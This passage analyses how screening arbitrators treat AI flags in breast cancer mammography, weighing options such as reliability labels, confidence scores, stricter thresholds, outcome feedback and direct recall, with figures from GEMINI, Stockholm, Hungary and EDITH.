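Recording a decision early could make arbitrators discount AI flags more. An arbitrator who has just passed a case has to reverse that decision to uphold a flag, and the subtle cancers that only an AI marks are the ones an unaided arbitrator is most likely to pass. The problem is worse in the consensus meetings in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, because two of the three people present have already judged the case unremarkable. Arbitrators in Stockholm and London overruled most AI flags, so deference, which early recording is meant to prevent, may be the less common mistake.

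An unaided reading adds little time. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* quotes an average of 59 seconds per reading, so reading all 1,345 flags in GEMINI unaided would have added about 22 hours of panel time over seven months.

### Measured reliability for each type of finding

Another approach is to show the source together with its record. For example, a note beside the box could give how many of 100 lone AI flags on asymmetries at this threshold turned out to be cancer. Arbitrators would then not have to guess the AI's reliability from memory. The type of finding matters a lot, because most of the AI's Strasbourg marks on masses were cancer, but very few of those on asymmetries were.

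Any accuracy figure shown with a disputed flag should come from similar disputed cases. The AI's overall accuracy does not fit these cases, because a colleague has already judged that no recall is needed, which makes cancer less likely. In GEMINI, the relevant group is the 1,345 flags that remained after routine reading led to no recall, and the panels found cancer in 0.8% of them. Accurate labels would not necessarily make arbitrators more willing to accept AI flags, since an arbitrator who saw "0.8%" beside every box might reasonably dismiss more of them than before.

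That figure is also a minimum, because nobody has tested the women the panels did not recall. If arbitrators wrongly dismissed every flag on a certain kind of finding, those flags would have a measured reliability of zero, and the label would encourage arbitrators to keep dismissing them. Reliability therefore has to be measured on archived images with several years of follow-up, like those in the London study, rather than on the service's own recalls.

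Archived figures go out of date. Mia flagged 14.6% of women in GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the mammography software had changed. The vendor had recommended recalibration, but there was no time for it. Small numbers also make the risk hard to estimate precisely. With 11 cancers in 1,345 flags, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.5%, and dividing the flags by type of finding would leave only a few cancers in each group.

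### Scores, fewer flags and better explanations

A confidence score separates the AI's strong flags from its weak ones. Arbitrators in Aberdeen and Hungary saw only a recommendation to recall and the outlined areas, not a score. In simulations across the three periods in the table, a stricter threshold would have kept 31 of the 35 cancers but only 1,627 of the 3,555 flags. Among the women the arbitrators recalled, 37% of those with strong flags had cancer, compared with 10% of those with weak ones.

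The arbitrators recognised part of this difference from the images without knowing the scores, recalling 5.1% of the women with strong flags and 2.2% of those with weak ones. A score would be most useful when they can't decide from the images.

The Stockholm panels had scores and still overruled 95% of flags raised by AI alone. MASAI, another Swedish trial, gives readers a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks on the image (AuntMinnieEurope, *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*), but at the reading stage rather than specifically at arbitration. No study in these programmes has randomly shown or withheld the score at arbitration.

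It is easy to misread a score of 73 out of 100 as a 73% chance of cancer. Low scores can also reassure arbitrators too much. One of the cancers that the Stockholm panels found had a score just above the threshold, and a panel that took the score as a measure of risk could have dismissed the flag.

Raising the threshold is simpler, because weak flags never reach the arbitrator. In GEMINI, it would have avoided 449 reviews and 10 recalls but missed one of the 11 extra cancers. This simulation assumes that arbitrators would have treated the remaining flags as they did. The main hope behind this option is that arbitrators would take each flag more seriously after seeing fewer false alarms, but only a live comparison could show whether they do.

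Showing fewer boxes per case could also help, since surplus boxes may have distracted the London pairs. Mia, for example, marks at most three areas. Showing only the highest-scoring area would go further, but would leave a cancer unmarked whenever the AI scored a harmless spot higher.

Better explanations are harder to build. Warren and colleagues call for more explainable AI, and GEMINI's list of reasons for dismissal suggests what an explanation should address. Unchanged appearance was the most common reason, followed by benign features (30.2%) and calcified blood vessels (7.0%). Only 2.4% of dismissals were because the panel saw no lesion. An AI that compared the current images with earlier ones could withhold many of the dismissed flags and add "new since the last screen" to the rest, which would give an arbitrator far more information than a box does.

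The 2.4% is also relevant to the suggestion that arbitrators overrule AI flags because they can't see what the AI found. In GEMINI, the panels nearly always saw something at the marked spot and judged it harmless. But most of those flags were false alarms, and any cancers the panels missed could still be concentrated among the roughly 30 cases in which they saw nothing.

### Feedback on outcomes

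Arbitrators could learn how far to trust an AI if they found out what happened to the women it flagged. A small audit in Bradford, involving only human readers, suggests that feedback changes behaviour. In an abstract from *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, Khan, Smith and Wason describe readers whose recall rates had stayed above 5% despite mentoring. The department asked them to review images they had flagged but the second and third readers had judged normal. Their average recall rate fell from 5.28% to 4.7% as first readers and from 5.6% to 3.9% as second readers.

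The audit had no comparison group and used colleagues' decisions as the standard rather than the women's later health. The abstract gives no figures for missed cancers. Readers who see only their overruled flags learn to flag less, whether or not the flags were right.

Balanced feedback also needs the cancers that later appeared where an arbitrator had dismissed a box. Collecting these takes up to three years in England, by which time the AI may be a different version. Old cases with known outcomes provide feedback sooner. The London readers practised on 100 of them before the study, and a service could mix a few into its arbitration lists every month. This would take up senior readers' time, and a practice set with many cancers would give them a false idea of how often the AI is right.

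It is easier to let arbitrators get used to an AI's flags than to show them the outcomes. The EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a set-up period at each centre in which experts may consider the AI's result alongside their own opinion, partly to get used to it. But an arbitrator can't learn from exposure alone which flags were right.

### Very high scores straight to recall

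The last option would send a woman directly to the assessment clinic, without arbitration, if her AI score were above a certain level. Nobody could then overrule the AI's strongest flags.

The threshold for direct recall would have to be very high. If GEMINI had recalled every woman whose flag met the stricter setting, its recall rate would have risen from 4.5% to nearly 13%. The panels recalled 45 of those 896 women, finding 10 cancers, so direct recall would have added the other 851. If one missed cancer again counts as much as 32 needless recalls, recalling them would be worthwhile only if about 26 had a cancer that the panels missed. In Hungary, direct recall would be worthwhile only with about 8 missed cancers among 260 women in the extended pilot and about 13 among 433 in live use. Neither paper reports results for the very highest scores, where direct recall would make most sense.

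Direct recall would also bring women in for the false alarms that arbitrators dismiss most easily, such as a scar that has looked the same for ten years. And it would only move the label effect to the clinic. GEMINI's clinicians told recalled women that an AI tool had found an area needing further evaluation, so the clinic knew the source. If the first extra images look normal, whoever decides whether to go on to a biopsy could discount the AI. The Hungarian paper recommends checking how well clinics assess such women, to avoid missing cancers the AI has found.

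In EDITH, by contrast, cases with very high AI scores always go to arbitration in the procedure where the AI reads first, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. The AI's strongest flags therefore always get another human review, but the arbitrator can overrule them. Recalling participants on the AI's opinion alone would break the trial's promise to them that at least two human experts make the final decision.
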